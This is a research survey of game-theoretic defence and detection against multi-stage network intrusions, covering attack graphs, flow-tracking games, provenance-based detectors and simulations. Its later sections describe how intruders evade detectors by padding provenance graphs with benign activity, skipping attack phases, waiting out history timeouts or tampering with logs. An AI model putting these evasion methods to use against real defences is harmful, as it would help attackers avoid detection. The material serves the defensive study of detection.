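An *attack graph* maps the steps an attacker can take from an entry point to a target. Each node is something the attacker can control, such as a laptop, a program or an administrator's account, and each arrow is a step that becomes possible once the attacker controls the node it leaves. To turn the graph into a game, a modeller marks the entry points and targets, decides where the defender can inspect, and sets the resources each inspection uses. The attacker chooses a route and the defender chooses which nodes to inspect, often by giving each node a probability of inspection. In a multi-stage campaign, each stage has its own targets, and the attacker must reach one before the next stage begins.

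Suppose an intruder enters through a public web server, which the defender cannot inspect. From there he can reach machines *a* and *b*. Machine *a* leads to *c*, machine *b* leads to *c* or *d*, and both *c* and *d* lead to the customer database. He has three routes, *a*–*c*, *b*–*c* and *b*–*d*. Inspection costs 4 at *a*, 3 at *b*, 2 at *c* and 6 at *d*.

| Nodes inspected | Routes left open | Cost |
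|---|---|---|
| *c* | *b*–*d* | 2 |
| *b* | *a*–*c* | 3 |
| *b* and *c* | None | 5 |
| *a* and *b* | None | 7 |
| *c* and *d* | None | 8 |

A set of nodes that blocks every route is a *cut*, and the one with the lowest total cost is the *minimum cut*. Here it consists of *b* and *c*. To see why no cut costs less, we can treat each node's cost as the capacity of a pipe. Two units of water can flow through *a* and *c*, and three more through *b* and *d*, without exceeding any capacity. A cut has to stop all five units, and no node can stop more than its capacity, so every cut costs at least 5.

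Standard algorithms find minimum cuts quickly even in large graphs, without listing the routes, which can far outnumber the machines. For example, 20 layers of two machines each, with every machine connected to both machines in the next layer, contain only 40 machines but more than a million routes.

### Inspecting suspicious data flows

*A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to the programs and files inside a computer system. Information flow tracking tags data from a suspicious source, such as a network connection. The tag spreads with the data, so if a program reads a tagged file and writes a new one, the new file is tagged too. At chosen points, called traps, the system checks tagged data against security rules and stops anything that breaks them. These checks use rules instead of anomaly scores,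 but the problem of where to place them is the same.

The graph comes from the system's logs. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its arrows are recorded flows of information. Tagging everything would slow the system and cause false alarms, while tagging too little would let attacks through.

For a one-stage attack, Moothedath and colleagues found that the defender should tag and inspect all the nodes in a minimum cut with equal probability, and the attacker should take a route that passes exactly one of them. In the example, if the defender inspected *b* more often than *c*, the attacker would take *a*–*c*. He avoids *b*–*c* because it passes both nodes. He has no preference between *a*–*c* and *b*–*d*, but he can't always take the same one, because she would then stop inspecting the other node to save resources.

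*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to a defender who makes mistakes. Several tagged flows move through the graph at once, and exactly one is malicious. Both players see where the flows are, but only the attacker knows which one is his. The players take turns, and on her turn the defender inspects one flow or none. An inspection misses the malicious flow with one fixed probability and flags a harmless flow as malicious with another. If she flags a harmless flow, the game ends and the attacker gets his full reward.

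With *W* tagged flows and *r* nodes in the minimum cut, the defender inspects each of those nodes with probability

1 / min(*W*, *r*).

The formula reflects her limit of one inspection per turn, which means her inspection probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. At most min(*W*, *r*) of the nodes can have a flow waiting at once. In the example with *b* and *c*, three tagged flows would give a probability of 1/2 for each node. If inspections miss 20% of malicious flows, she catches the attacker 40% of the time on either of his preferred routes.

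In this solution, inspection costs determine where the defender inspects, but not how often. The derivation assumes that catching the attacker is worth far more than an inspection costs.

### A test on a data theft

Moothedath and colleagues tested the 2020 model on logs from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attackers in the exercise used stolen credentials to copy sensitive files out of a computer. The resulting graph had 299 nodes and 6,398 arrows. Thirteen routes led from the entry points to the target, a system file that lists user accounts. The minimum cut had only two nodes, one of them the program that grants administrator rights.

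The researchers simulated 1,000 attacks for each setting, choosing one of the 13 routes at random for each attack. With three tagged flows, the theory recommends inspecting each of the two nodes half the time. The defender did better at that rate than at 40% or 20%, as expected given that the researchers had set the reward for catching the attacker at 1,000. The defender did worse with a more resource-intensive cut, and worse still with nodes that did not form a cut.

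Another test used the attackers' actual route to compare the model with inspection rules written by experts. The experts' rules inspected the malicious flow at three nodes, while the minimum cut inspected it at one. The researchers made the cost of inspecting a node proportional to the share of all information flows that passed through it. The node in the cut handled about 0.6% of flows, while the busiest of the experts' three handled nearly 17%.

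The minimum cut did better when inspections were expensive, and the experts' rules did better when they were cheap. The test assumed that one inspection catches 80% of attacks, so three independent inspections catch 99.2%. With the test's payoffs, the experts' rules should do better until inspecting every flow once costs a little more than twice the value of catching the attacker.

The theory does not predict the experts' advantage, because a defender in equilibrium should not be able to gain by adding inspections. The proof treats the chance of detection on a route as the chance of at least one inspection multiplied by the chance that an inspection works, so a second inspection never catches what the first one missed. In the test, a second inspection can catch it, so a minimum cut may be a poor choice where inspections use few resources and fail independently. The test also set the false-positive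 rate to zero, which favoured the experts' rules because extra inspections could not cause false alarms.

### Campaigns with several stages

In the multi-stage version of the 2018 game, the attacker must reach a target in each stage, in order. He earns a reward at each target, but if the defender catches him, he incurs a penalty and the game ends. He knows which stage he has reached but not where the inspections are. The defender can't observe his stage, so she has to use the same inspection probabilities in every stage.

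If the attacker knew these probabilities, his best route would be easy to find. His chance of getting through is the product of his chances at each node. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the safest route becomes a shortest-path problem in which each node has length −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detection there. Moothedath and colleagues use *p* itself as the length, which works well only when *p* is small. Adding *p* favors a route with one node at 60% (total 0.6) over one with three nodes at 25% (total 0.75), but the attacker is slightly more likely to get through the second (42% against 40%). He would then weigh the rewards of the later stages against the added risk of reaching them.

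The defender's best response is harder to compute. Each additional inspection on a route helps less than the one before, a property called submodularity. Moothedath and colleagues use this property to prove that an efficient algorithm can find a response worth at least half as much as the best one.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder still, and no known method does it efficiently for games of this type in general. Moothedath and colleagues therefore look for a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over both players' joint actions from which neither player gains on average by switching strategies. The usual example is a traffic light, which coordinates two drivers so that neither gains by ignoring it.

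Their algorithm splits the two players into many smaller ones, each of which makes a single local decision, such as whether to tag a particular file. The number of small players is

*N*(*M* + 2) + *L* + 1

for *N* nodes, *M* stages and *L* security rules. With 10 nodes, three stages and 100 rules, that is 151 players. The full game, which records the tags, traps and rules in use at the attacker's node, would have 245,761 states with two entry points.

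This makes the problem manageable but weakens the result. In a local equilibrium, a player can't gain by changing a single decision, but might gain by changing several at once. An intruder and a defender also have no shared signal to coordinate their actions. If the defender chooses her actions independently of the intruder's, the properties of the correlated equilibrium may not hold, because this game is not zero-sum.

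### When neither side knows who the other is

The flow-tracking games assume that an attacker is present, but in practice the defender may not know whether an account belongs to an intruder or an employee. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) builds a campaign model around this uncertainty. It starts with a static Bayesian game, in which each user has a *type* (here, employee or intruder) that only the user knows. Both sides act at the same time, so the defender can rely only on her initial estimate of how common intruders are.

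Suppose the defender thinks 5% of accounts of one type belong to intruders. Restricting an intruder's account saves her 50, and restricting an employee's loses her 4. Restricting an account is worthwhile only if the probability that it belongs to an intruder is above 4/54, or about 7.4%, so she leaves these accounts alone.

In a signalling game, the defender sees the user's action before she responds. Suppose employees ask for administrator rights on 20% of days and intruders on 60%. A request raises her estimate from 5% to 13.6%, so she now restricts the account. But an intruder who expects this can ask less often. If he asked on about 30% of days, a request would raise her estimate only to about 7.4%, where both responses are equally good for her. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies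 by Bayes' theorem wherever it applies.

A multi-stage game repeats this as the intruder moves through the network, and the defender carries her belief over from stage to stage. If the intruder asked for rights at three stages in a row at the 60% rate, the defender's estimate would rise from 5% to 13.6%, 32% and then 59%. Even the cautious 30% rate would stop being safe, because a second request would raise her estimate from 7.4% to about 11%. The intruder therefore has to behave more like an employee as suspicion grows, or accept a greater risk.

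Huang and Zhu make both sides uncertain by letting the defender plant decoy files and machines. Suppose an intruder thinks that 30% of companies use decoys, and then finds an unprotected file server. If such servers are twice as common in companies with decoys, his estimate of the chance that this company uses them rises to 46%, and he may decide to leave the server alone. Decoys can therefore protect real files even if no intruder opens the decoys.

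Huang and Zhu's case study is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. An attacker usually has to get through a plant's computer network before he can do any physical harm. In a multi-stage model, the value of an early defensive action can include the damage it prevents several stages later. Modeling each stage as a separate game would leave out that benefit.

### Choosing a route one step at a time

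Rass, König and Panaousis introduced the Cut-the-Rope game in 2019. In the original version, the attacker commits to a whole route in advance. While the defender is away, he advances along it and leaves a backdoor at each node. When she returns, she checks a node and, if she finds a backdoor there, removes it, which sends him back to the node before it.

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) let the attacker choose his next step at every node, based on where he is, how many steps he has taken and what he knows about the defences. His problem is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken.

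The defender visits at random moments, at an average rate of *λ*_D, and the attacker takes steps at an average rate of *λ*. The next event is therefore always one of his steps with probability *λ*/(*λ* + *λ*_D), however long the defender has been away. His chance of taking at least *n* steps before she returns is

(*λ* / (*λ* + *λ*_D))^*n*.

In the experiments, the attacker takes two steps for every visit on average, so each step has a 2/3 chance of coming before the next visit. He reaches a target two steps away with probability 44% and a target five steps away with probability 13%.

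The defender chooses a fixed number of nodes to protect and always catches an attacker who enters one of them. She doesn't know where he is, so she assumes he is equally likely to be at any node except the targets. She tries to minimise the chance that he reaches a target before her next visit.

Kouam and Rass consider attackers with different amounts of information. A fully informed attacker knows exactly which nodes are protected. A blind attacker assumes that every node is equally likely to be protected. A partly informed attacker estimates how likely each node is to be protected. The defender doesn't know these estimates, but she knows the distribution they come from because she has influenced it by leaving misleading traces.

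In one of their examples, two short routes through nodes B and C each succeed 80% of the time if unprotected, and a longer route succeeds 35% of the time. The defender can protect one node. A fully informed attacker takes an unprotected short route and always has an 80% chance. If the defender can convince him that C is slightly more likely to have protection than B, he goes through B. She protects B and catches him. (The paper's version sends the attacker to the node he thinks is more likely to have protection, which appears to be a slip, but the argument works with B and C swapped.)

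Kouam and Rass prove that a defender who plans for an attacker's uncertain beliefs never does worse than one who plans for a fully informed attacker, but only if the attacker's beliefs follow the distribution the defender expects. The blind case is optimistic too, because the defender can work out which route the attacker will take and protect it.

They also rule out randomised defences, because they consider these hard for companies to carry out. In the example, this restriction doubles the informed attacker's chance of success. If the defender tossed a coin each time to choose between B and C, even an attacker who knew about the coin would have only a 40% chance of success, rather than 80%.

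### Results on three networks

Kouam and Rass tested their method on attack graphs for a modular robot arm (MARA), a mobile robot that moves goods (MiR100) and a deliberately insecure web application (Unguard). They compared it with random protection and with a simple rule that assumes the attacker will take the shortest route.

The MARA graph has only 9 nodes and 9 arrows. Of the three defences compared, the one that protected the nodes closest to the targets did best. This makes sense because the model assumes the attacker may already be anywhere in the network, and protection near the entrance does nothing against an attacker who starts beyond it.

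The MiR100 graph has 16 nodes and 24 arrows, and many pairs of entry points and targets have only one route between them. The attacker's information made no difference because he had few routes to choose from. With five protected nodes, his chance of success was 2.5% under the model's defence and 16.7% under the shortest-route rule. With one protected node, both methods placed it at the same bottleneck.

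Unguard has 33 nodes, 57 arrows and four largely separate lines of attack, so protecting any single node cannot block them all. Here the best defence depended on what the attacker knew. It gave priority to nodes shared by several routes, such as a database on two lines of attack. Under this defence, the attacker's chance of success fell from about 37.5% with one protected node to 9% with five. With five nodes chosen by the shortest-route rule, it was still 27.5%, because the attacker could usually switch to a parallel route.

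The differences are large, but the alternatives were weak. The experiments did not include a cut close to the targets, which would be a natural rival to the model's defence when detection is perfect. The percentages are also averages over all the attacker's possible starting positions, some only a step from a target, so they do not estimate how often an attacker entering from outside would succeed.

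The payoff also covers only one idle period. An attacker five steps from an unprotected target has a 13% chance of reaching it before the defender's next visit. If he keeps his position when the defender finds nothing, his chance rises to 35% over two periods, 57% over three and more than 99% over ten. A defence that performs well over one period may therefore only delay an intruder who keeps trying.

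Kouam and Rass acknowledge that their defender never updates her beliefs. They assume that she gets no alerts before she chooses the next set of nodes, for example because analysts examine the sensor data offline. Even if she removed a backdoor next to the database yesterday, she treats every position as equally likely today. They also acknowledge that real sensors miss some attacks. If the sensor on a protected node missed one intruder in five, the attacker might still choose a route through that node over a much longer unprotected one.

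### What the players know and what it costs to compute

The models make different trade-offs between realism and ease of solution.

| Model | What the attacker knows | What the defender knows | What carries over | How computation grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moothedath and colleagues, 2018 | His position and stage, but not the inspections | Her inspections, but not his stage | Position and completed stages | States grow exponentially with nodes, but a local equilibrium takes polynomial time |
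| Moothedath and colleagues, 2020 | All flows, and which is his | All flows, but not which is malicious | Positions of the flows | States grow as *N*^*W*, but a minimum cut takes polynomial time |
| Huang and Zhu | His own type, and an estimate of hers | Her own type, and an estimate of his | Position and both sides' beliefs | Strategies and beliefs depend on each other at every stage |
| Kouam and Rass | The protected nodes, exactly, roughly or not at all | Nothing about his position | Position and steps taken, within one idle period | Possible sets of protected nodes multiply rapidly |

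The minimum-cut solution is quick to compute partly because it uses little of what the defender has seen. Suppose one of three tagged flows is malicious, inspections miss 20% of attacks and there are no false positives. If the defender inspects one flow and finds nothing, the chance that it is malicious falls from 33% to 9%, and the chance for each of the others rises to 45%. She would do better to inspect those next, but the equilibrium strategy gives every flow at a node in the cut the same chance of inspection.

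For the data-theft graph, with 299 nodes and three flows, a direct solution would involve tens of millions of states. The minimum cut avoids almost all of that work. Kouam and Rass's problem has fewer states, because each state is just the attacker's node and the number of steps he has taken, but the defender has many choices. If she could protect any five of the 28 Unguard nodes that are not targets, she would have 98,280 options, and with ten protected nodes she would have more than 13 million. Kouam and Rass check every option against the blind attacker. In the other cases, they use integer programming, which can often rule out many options at once.

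Uncertain beliefs add computation, because the program has to work out the attacker's best route for each sampled belief. Under the paper's formula, estimating the success rate against a given defence to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 738 sampled beliefs.

Industrial plants are harder still, because their states include thousands of continuously changing voltages, pressures and temperatures. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games*, estimate that with 1,000 to 10,000 such variables, a single update of a standard solution method takes between a billion and a trillion arithmetic operations. The defender in their game keeps reconfiguring the plant to disrupt an attacker rather than running a detector, but the computing problem is the same.

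Tian and colleagues reduce the computation by using the fact that the attacker has only a few entry points into the plant and the defender can change only a few components at a time. This lets them compress the calculation so that the time per step grows as *nr*² instead of *n*², where *n* is the number of variables and *r* is the size of the compressed description. With *n* at 10,000 and *r* at 10, each step is about 100 times faster, ignoring constant factors. On a simulated power system, their method cut the number of parameters by 94% and reduced the defender's payoff by 2.3%.

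However, both players in that game can see the state of the plant. A defender looking for a hidden intruder has to track a probability for every state the intruder might have reached. If the intruder could hold any combination of the 33 nodes in the Unguard graph, the defender would have to track about 8.6 billion probabilities, whereas Hammar and Stadler's defender needs only one.

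## Linking the steps of a campaign into one alarm

A defender who cannot track every position an intruder might hold can instead sample possible intrusions and calculate how well they explain the traffic as a whole. *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (Grana, Wolpert and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector that uses this method. It looks for extra traffic that spreads through a network as an intruder would, even if the increase on each connection is too small to justify an alarm by itself.

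### Comparing traffic with and without an intruder

In the model of Grana and colleagues, each machine sends ordinary messages to its neighbours at random times and at a known average rate. A compromised machine also sends a few malicious messages, each of which takes over the machine that receives it. The defender sees the time, sender and receiver of every message, but not which messages are malicious.

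If *D* is the full record of messages, the detector calculates the ratio

*L* = P(*D* | intruder) / P(*D* | no intruder)

and raises an alarm when *L* is high enough. The denominator follows directly from the normal rates. The numerator is harder, because the defender doesn't know which machines the intruder took over, or when. If she knew the order *s* of the takeovers and their times *t*, she could calculate the probability of the record from the message rates. Since she doesn't, she averages over all the possibilities:

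P(*D* | intruder) = Σ_*s* ∫ P(*D* | *s*, *t*) P(*s*, *t* | intruder) d*t*.

Grana and colleagues estimate this average by simulating many intrusions from their attacker model, calculating how probable the observed traffic would be under each, and taking the mean.

A small example shows why order matters. Suppose machine A can send messages to B, and B can send messages to C. In any hour, a link has a 10% chance of being busy if its sender is clean and a 30% chance if an intruder controls the sender. The intruder starts at A and has a 50% chance of moving to B each hour that the link from A to B is busy. The defender watches for two hours and sees each link busy once.

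| What she observes | Probability without an intruder | Probability with an intruder | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B busy in the first hour, B–C in the second | 0.0081 | 0.0378 | 4.7 |
| B–C busy in the first hour, A–B in the second | 0.0081 | 0.0189 | 2.3 |

In the second case, the intruder could not have reached B in time to cause the traffic on B–C. A detector that looks only at normal behaviour gives both records the same score.

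Grana and colleagues compared their likelihood-ratio detector with a simple anomaly detector that uses only the ratio's denominator. For each test, they simulated 200 periods with an intruder and 200 without. The intruder's message rate ranged from 3% to 50% of the normal rate. In all nine groups of experiments, the likelihood-ratio detector caught at least as many attacks as the simple one at every false-positive rate. In two of the groups, it had no clear advantage at false-positive rates below 5%, where a working detector would have to operate.

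The simple detector was a fairly weak baseline because it also treated unusually quiet periods as suspicious. Grana and colleagues acknowledge that testing only for increases would fix this.

They also used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 11,362 users and 22,284 computers over nine months. The calculation was too slow for the whole network, so they extracted two of its busiest parts, each from a single hour. They took the connections and message rates from the records but simulated the ordinary messages and the intruder. Both detectors did worse than on the invented networks. From one starting point, the intruder could reach only three of 21 machines, so the rest of the network added only noise. In some cases the simple detector did no better than guessing, and the likelihood-ratio detector did only slightly better.

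The ratio requires a model of the intruder, and that model may be wrong. Random errors of up to 30% in the intruder's assumed message rates made little difference. When the model allowed him to take any route but he took only one, most of the detector's advantage at low false-positive rates disappeared. In another test, the model covered only a central route, while the intruder also explored machines on either side. The detector still did better than the simple one, although traffic outside the central route has the same probability in the numerator and the denominator and so cancels out of *L*. None of these simulated intruders chose his route in response to the detector. An intruder who knew which links the model left out could use them without raising *L*.

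### Following information from process to process

Messages between machines reveal little about what happens inside each machine. A provenance graph records how programs, files and connections there affect one another. Suppose a browser saves a file, the file runs as a program, and the program reads a list of passwords and then sends data out. Each kind of event also occurs in normal use, but the graph connects these events even if they are weeks apart.

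*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) used such graphs to detect whole campaigns. The system has rules for suspicious steps and assigns each step to one of seven stages, from initial compromise to covering tracks. Most rules look for a single event with certain prerequisites. When a process reads a sensitive file, for example, the read counts only if information could have reached that process from one that had already shown signs of compromise. In one five-day log, the rules reduced about three million events to 86 suspicious steps.

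These links can easily be misleading because information spreads so widely inside a computer. If a compromised web server writes to an error log and an administrator's program later reads the log, the graph connects that program to the intruder. HOLMES therefore counts how many separate programs the intruder would have to compromise to control the whole flow of information. The count is one if every process on the path descends from the web server, but two if the path includes the administrator's program. HOLMES gives priority to flows with low counts and ignores links with a count above three.

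HOLMES also learns which rules harmless activity triggers and how much data that activity normally involves. For example, a web server may read the password file once when it starts, so HOLMES ignores that amount of data but not a much larger amount.

To combine the remaining steps, HOLMES takes the most severe one at each stage and gives it a value *S*: 2 for low severity, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no suspicious step gets 1. The score for the campaign is

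*S*₁^1.1 × *S*₂^1.2 × … × *S*₇^1.7,

so later stages count for slightly more. One of the test attacks had a critical entry, a medium foothold, high-severity reconnaissance and theft, and a medium clean-up. Its score was

10^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 8^1.6 × 6^1.7 ≈ 1.16 million.

A step at only one stage scores 50 at most, so no single event can push the score very high.

Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES on nine attacks from a DARPA exercise, using 20 days of logs from seven computers. Attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The highest score for benign activity was 338, and the lowest score for an attack was 608, for an unfinished attack that had done no harm. Any threshold between these scores would have perfectly separated the attacks from benign activity, but the researchers had already seen the scores when they looked for a threshold.

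A two-week live test gives better evidence, because the researchers fixed the settings beforehand and did not know what the attackers would do. They observed no missed attacks, but some false alarms when administrators logged in from outside addresses. They saw no false alarms in another two weeks of only benign activity. The threshold in the live test was 1,378, to allow for movement between machines, so the unfinished attack with a score of 608 would not have triggered an alarm.

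HOLMES links events by information flow instead of by time, so an intruder cannot evade it just by waiting between steps. But it keeps the graph in memory, so the more computers it covers, the less history it can hold. Milajerdi and colleagues also acknowledge that an intruder could enter at several points that exchange no information. HOLMES would then split the attack into several smaller campaigns, each with its own score.

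### Order rules in network traffic

Burkow and colleagues' DeepChronos applies a similar idea to network flows instead of provenance graphs. A flow summarizes a connection by its addresses, ports, duration and amount of data. DeepChronos can therefore work with encrypted traffic, but it misses anything that happens only inside a computer.

The system assigns a flow to an attack phase only if three kinds of evidence agree. The earlier phases must already appear in the history of the addresses involved. The flow must also fit a rule for that phase, for example that a certain kind of scan comes from outside and targets an internal machine. Finally, a neural network estimates the probability that the flow is malicious, using that flow and the ones before it. By default, the system raises an alarm only when a history contains two different phases, so a suspected scan does not trigger an alarm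 unless another phase follows.

Burkow and colleagues used two data sets from test networks. DARPA 2000 contains a five-phase attack that ends by flooding a target with traffic. AIT-LDS V2 contains several days of simulated office activity and a longer intrusion, four phases of which are visible in network traffic. The table compares the best version of DeepChronos on each data set with a similar neural network that has no rules and with Kitsune, an anomaly detector that judges events separately.

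| Data and system | Malicious flows detected | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIT-LDS V2, DeepChronos | 99.0% | 0.03% |
| AIT-LDS V2, neural network alone | 98.8% | 0.18% |
| AIT-LDS V2, Kitsune | 23.1% | 1.25% |
| DARPA 2000, DeepChronos | 99.9% | 0.015% |
| DARPA 2000, neural network alone | 99.9% | 0.030% |
| DARPA 2000, Kitsune | 99.9% | 3.7% |

The rules hardly changed the detection rate, but they greatly reduced false positives. At their false positive rates, DeepChronos would flag about 220 of the roughly 734,000 benign flows in the two AIT-LDS V2 scenarios, and the neural network alone would flag about 1,300. There should be fewer alarms than flagged flows, because an alarm requires two phases.

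The test made the order rules look more reliable than they would be in practice, because after each flow the researchers updated the history with the true phase instead of the one DeepChronos had inferred. An early mistake therefore could not cause later ones.

The rules also follow the order of events in the data, which is unusual in AIT-LDS V2. Data theft starts near the beginning of that dataset, to contaminate the period that anomaly detectors would use for training. DeepChronos therefore looks for theft first, then scanning, exploitation and password cracking. A defender would have to rewrite these rules before using the system against an intruder who breaks in first and steals afterwards.

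Performance also fell when the attack varied without any attempt at evasion. The researchers trained the system on one AIT-LDS V2 scenario and tested it on another that used the same basic attack with much more scanning. In the password-cracking phase, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.03. The neural network alone did no better on that phase.

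### Delayed, reordered and missing phases

Burkow and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, so their figures measure how well DeepChronos recognises the recorded attacks. They do not measure how often it would catch an attacker who delays, reorders or omits phases to avoid it.

Skipped phases are a particular concern because the rules require a strict order. If the history does not contain the first phase, DeepChronos cannot assign any flow to the second, and without the second it cannot recognise the third. An intruder who has a stolen password, as the Change Healthcare intruders did, may not need to scan the network from outside. If the rules require a scan first, the system could miss the rest of the campaign even if the neural network flags the traffic as suspicious.

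One experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers erased the recorded history for a random 30% of flows in the second phase of the AIT-LDS V2 attack. DeepChronos misclassified 514 second-phase flows with the original rules, but missed only 13 with a revised rule that allowed the second phase without the first. But the researchers knew which phase would lose its history and relaxed the rule for that phase. A real attacker could choose a different phase to omit. Relaxing every rule would protect against this but also remove the order constraints that help reduce false positives.

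Waiting could have a similar effect, because DeepChronos deletes a history after a set period without activity. An intruder who waited longer than that would start again with no history. A defender can extend the period, but the system then has to store more histories, and unrelated mistakes have more time to combine into a false alarm.

### Hiding an attack among ordinary activity

An intruder can also keep every step of an attack and surround the steps with activity that looks normal. Wagner and Soto described this as a mimicry attack in 2002. Detectors at the time recorded short sequences of requests that each program normally made to the operating system, and flagged any unfamiliar sequence. Goyal, Han and colleagues explain in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* that a malicious program could add requests that had no effect, so that its sequences matched those of an approved program.

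In 2023, Goyal and colleagues showed that the same idea works against detectors that learn from provenance graphs. These detectors usually cut a graph into small pieces, reduce the pieces to a fixed-length list of numbers, and compare that list with lists from normal activity. An intruder can change the list by adding ordinary activity. Because each piece covers only a few steps, the detector also loses the link between the added activity and the compromised process that started it.

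Suppose a detector flags any graph in which more than 5% of the pieces are unusual. An attack with 1,000 unusual pieces out of 10,000 scores 10%. If the intruder's processes add 15,000 pieces of ordinary web browsing, the score falls to 4%, even though the whole attack is still in the graph.

Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors on more than 100 attack graphs. They only added activity to processes that the attacker controlled, so the attack itself stayed the same. Every attack evaded every detector. The table shows roughly how many recorded events they had to add to evade three of the detectors in every case.

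| Detector | Events added, browsing data | Events added, DARPA data |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

In the browsing data, the average attack graph had 28,000 events and the average benign graph had 295,000, so the intruder had to enlarge the attack graph to roughly normal size to evade StreamSpot. The researchers later cut the number of added events to 40,000 by choosing better activity to add. ProvDetector was the easiest to fool because it examines only the 20 most unusual paths through a graph. The intruder could hide the attack by filling most of those 20 places with copies of a rare but harmless path.

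The 100% figure covers a range of detectors but few attacks. One hundred of the graphs came from repeated runs of a single browser attack. The researchers also had to rebuild ProvDetector and another detector, Pagoda, and wrote their own version of a fifth type, so some results may not apply exactly to the original systems.

In most of the tests, the attacker could read the victim's logs and knew the detector's settings. After one setting was changed in each of three detectors, the old disguises still worked every time, except against one version of ProvDetector, where they worked 86% of the time. Running all three detectors together did not stop an attacker who combined disguises in the right order.

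In a live demonstration, an attacker who could not read the logs guessed what normal browsing looked like by visiting popular websites on his own machine. He evaded two of the three detectors, StreamSpot and Unicorn, but only partly succeeded against ProvDetector, so knowledge of the victim made some difference.

Goyal and colleagues did not test HOLMES. Adding harmless activity would not lower its score, because HOLMES scores each stage by its most severe step. But it depends on rules that an intruder may be able to avoid. *SoK* (2026), a review of how detectors reason about time, cites an analysis in which small changes to commands evaded many public detection rules. *SoK* concludes that neither learned detectors nor rules were robust by construction in the settings researchers had tested.

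### Recent attempts to resist mimicry

Some newer systems have done better against Goyal and colleagues' attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes ProvFusion, which combines several views of each process or file instead of judging a whole graph at once. When the researchers added between 1,000 and 5,000 events to disguise the attack, overall accuracy fell modestly, but the malicious activity remained detectable.

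This is encouraging, but the additions were smaller than the 9,000 to 300,000 events that had reliably fooled the three older detectors. A detector that judges small parts of a graph should be less sensitive to activity elsewhere in it, so larger additions might not have changed the result, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they would have.

*ProvAgent* (2026) altered another set of DARPA logs using code released by Goyal and colleagues, and reports stable detection. ProvAgent learns what each kind of program normally does, so if a compromised mail program behaves like a browser, the added activity makes it look more suspicious. An attacker who knew this could copy the normal behaviour of the compromised program. The attacker in the live demonstration did this by using a compromised browser to visit websites.

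Both retests used a disguise that Goyal and colleagues had designed for older detectors. In the original experiments, a disguise designed for one type of detector usually failed against another, and the attacker succeeded by choosing or combining methods to suit the target. A new detector's success against the published attack is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who had studied that detector. The retests also added activity to an existing attack without delaying, reordering or omitting its steps, so they do not test the weakness that Burkow and colleagues leave open.

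*MirGuard* (2025) also makes resistance to manipulation a design goal. *SoK* lists two more defences: R-CAID, which ties the description of each event to its root cause, and KnowHow, which reports robustness to several mimicry attacks. Tying events to their root cause addresses the weakness that Goyal and colleagues exploited, since copied browsing would remain linked to the process the intruder compromised.

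Even these links depend on an accurate record. Milajerdi and colleagues exclude attacks on the operating system and its logs, and Goyal and colleagues assume that the logs remain intact. According to *SoK*, most detectors of this kind simply assume that an attacker cannot control the evidence. If an intruder deletes or backdates the record of his entry, a rule that looks for theft after entry may detect the theft but have nothing to connect it to.

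## Tests with simulated networks and AI attackers

A simulator can include an attacker who has studied the defence, which the retests of ProvFusion and ProvAgent lacked, and it lets both sides fail as often as they need to. No company would allow thousands of intrusions on its own network to train a defence, and the training would take too long. *DeepStage* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) trained a defence on 2,000 campaigns of 50 to 100 steps, with each step covering five minutes of activity. Run one after another at normal speed, these campaigns would take roughly one to two years.

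Researchers usually train the defending program with reinforcement learning, which scores the result of each action. If the attacker follows a script, the program learns to beat that script. To prepare it for an attacker who adapts, researchers train both sides against each other, as Hammar and Stadler did before testing the trained programs in an emulated network.

### An anomaly detector inside the simulation

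Many simulators give the defender a "detect" action that finds an intruder with a fixed probability. An intruder who scans the whole network at once is then no easier to catch than one who tries a single machine, so a simulated attacker has no reason to be careful. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) instead puts a working anomaly detector into the simulation.

The computers in CyGym run jobs for their users and pass any they cannot run to a neighbour, which creates ordinary traffic. The detector, an Isolation Forest, learns from this traffic before the attacker can act. This standard method splits the data at random and treats an event as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The attacker's scans and break-ins also create traffic, which probably differs in pattern from the job traffic, so the chance of detection depends on what the attacker does.

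The defender can retrain the detector, change its sensitivity, and choose when to switch it on. If she waits, the detector has more data to learn from, but the data may include an attack that has already begun, so the poisoning problem becomes part of her decision. She sees each computer's configuration and anomaly score but not whether the attacker controls it. The attacker knows which computers he controls but not their anomaly scores.

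The attacker may also have a *zero-day*, a way of breaking in that the defender does not know about. Both players know the probability distribution it is drawn from, but only the attacker knows which one he has. The defender learns which one it is when the attacker uses it.

### Adding strategies and solving again

A strategy in this game is a rule for what to do after every possible series of observations, so there are too many strategies to list. Lanier and Vorobeychik use a version of the *double oracle* method, which starts with a few strategies and adds more as they become useful.

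In the two-server game, for example, the analyst's only strategy at the start is to inspect A, and the intruder's is to raid A. The intruder's best response is to raid B, so the method adds that to his list. The analyst's best response to a raid on B is to inspect B, so the method adds that to hers. Solving the game with both lists gives the earlier equilibrium, in which she inspects A three nights in four. Neither player can now gain from a new strategy, so the method stops.

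CyGym keeps a list of trained programs for each player. It simulates every pairing to estimate the payoffs, solves the resulting small game, trains a new program for each player against the other's current mixture of programs, and repeats.

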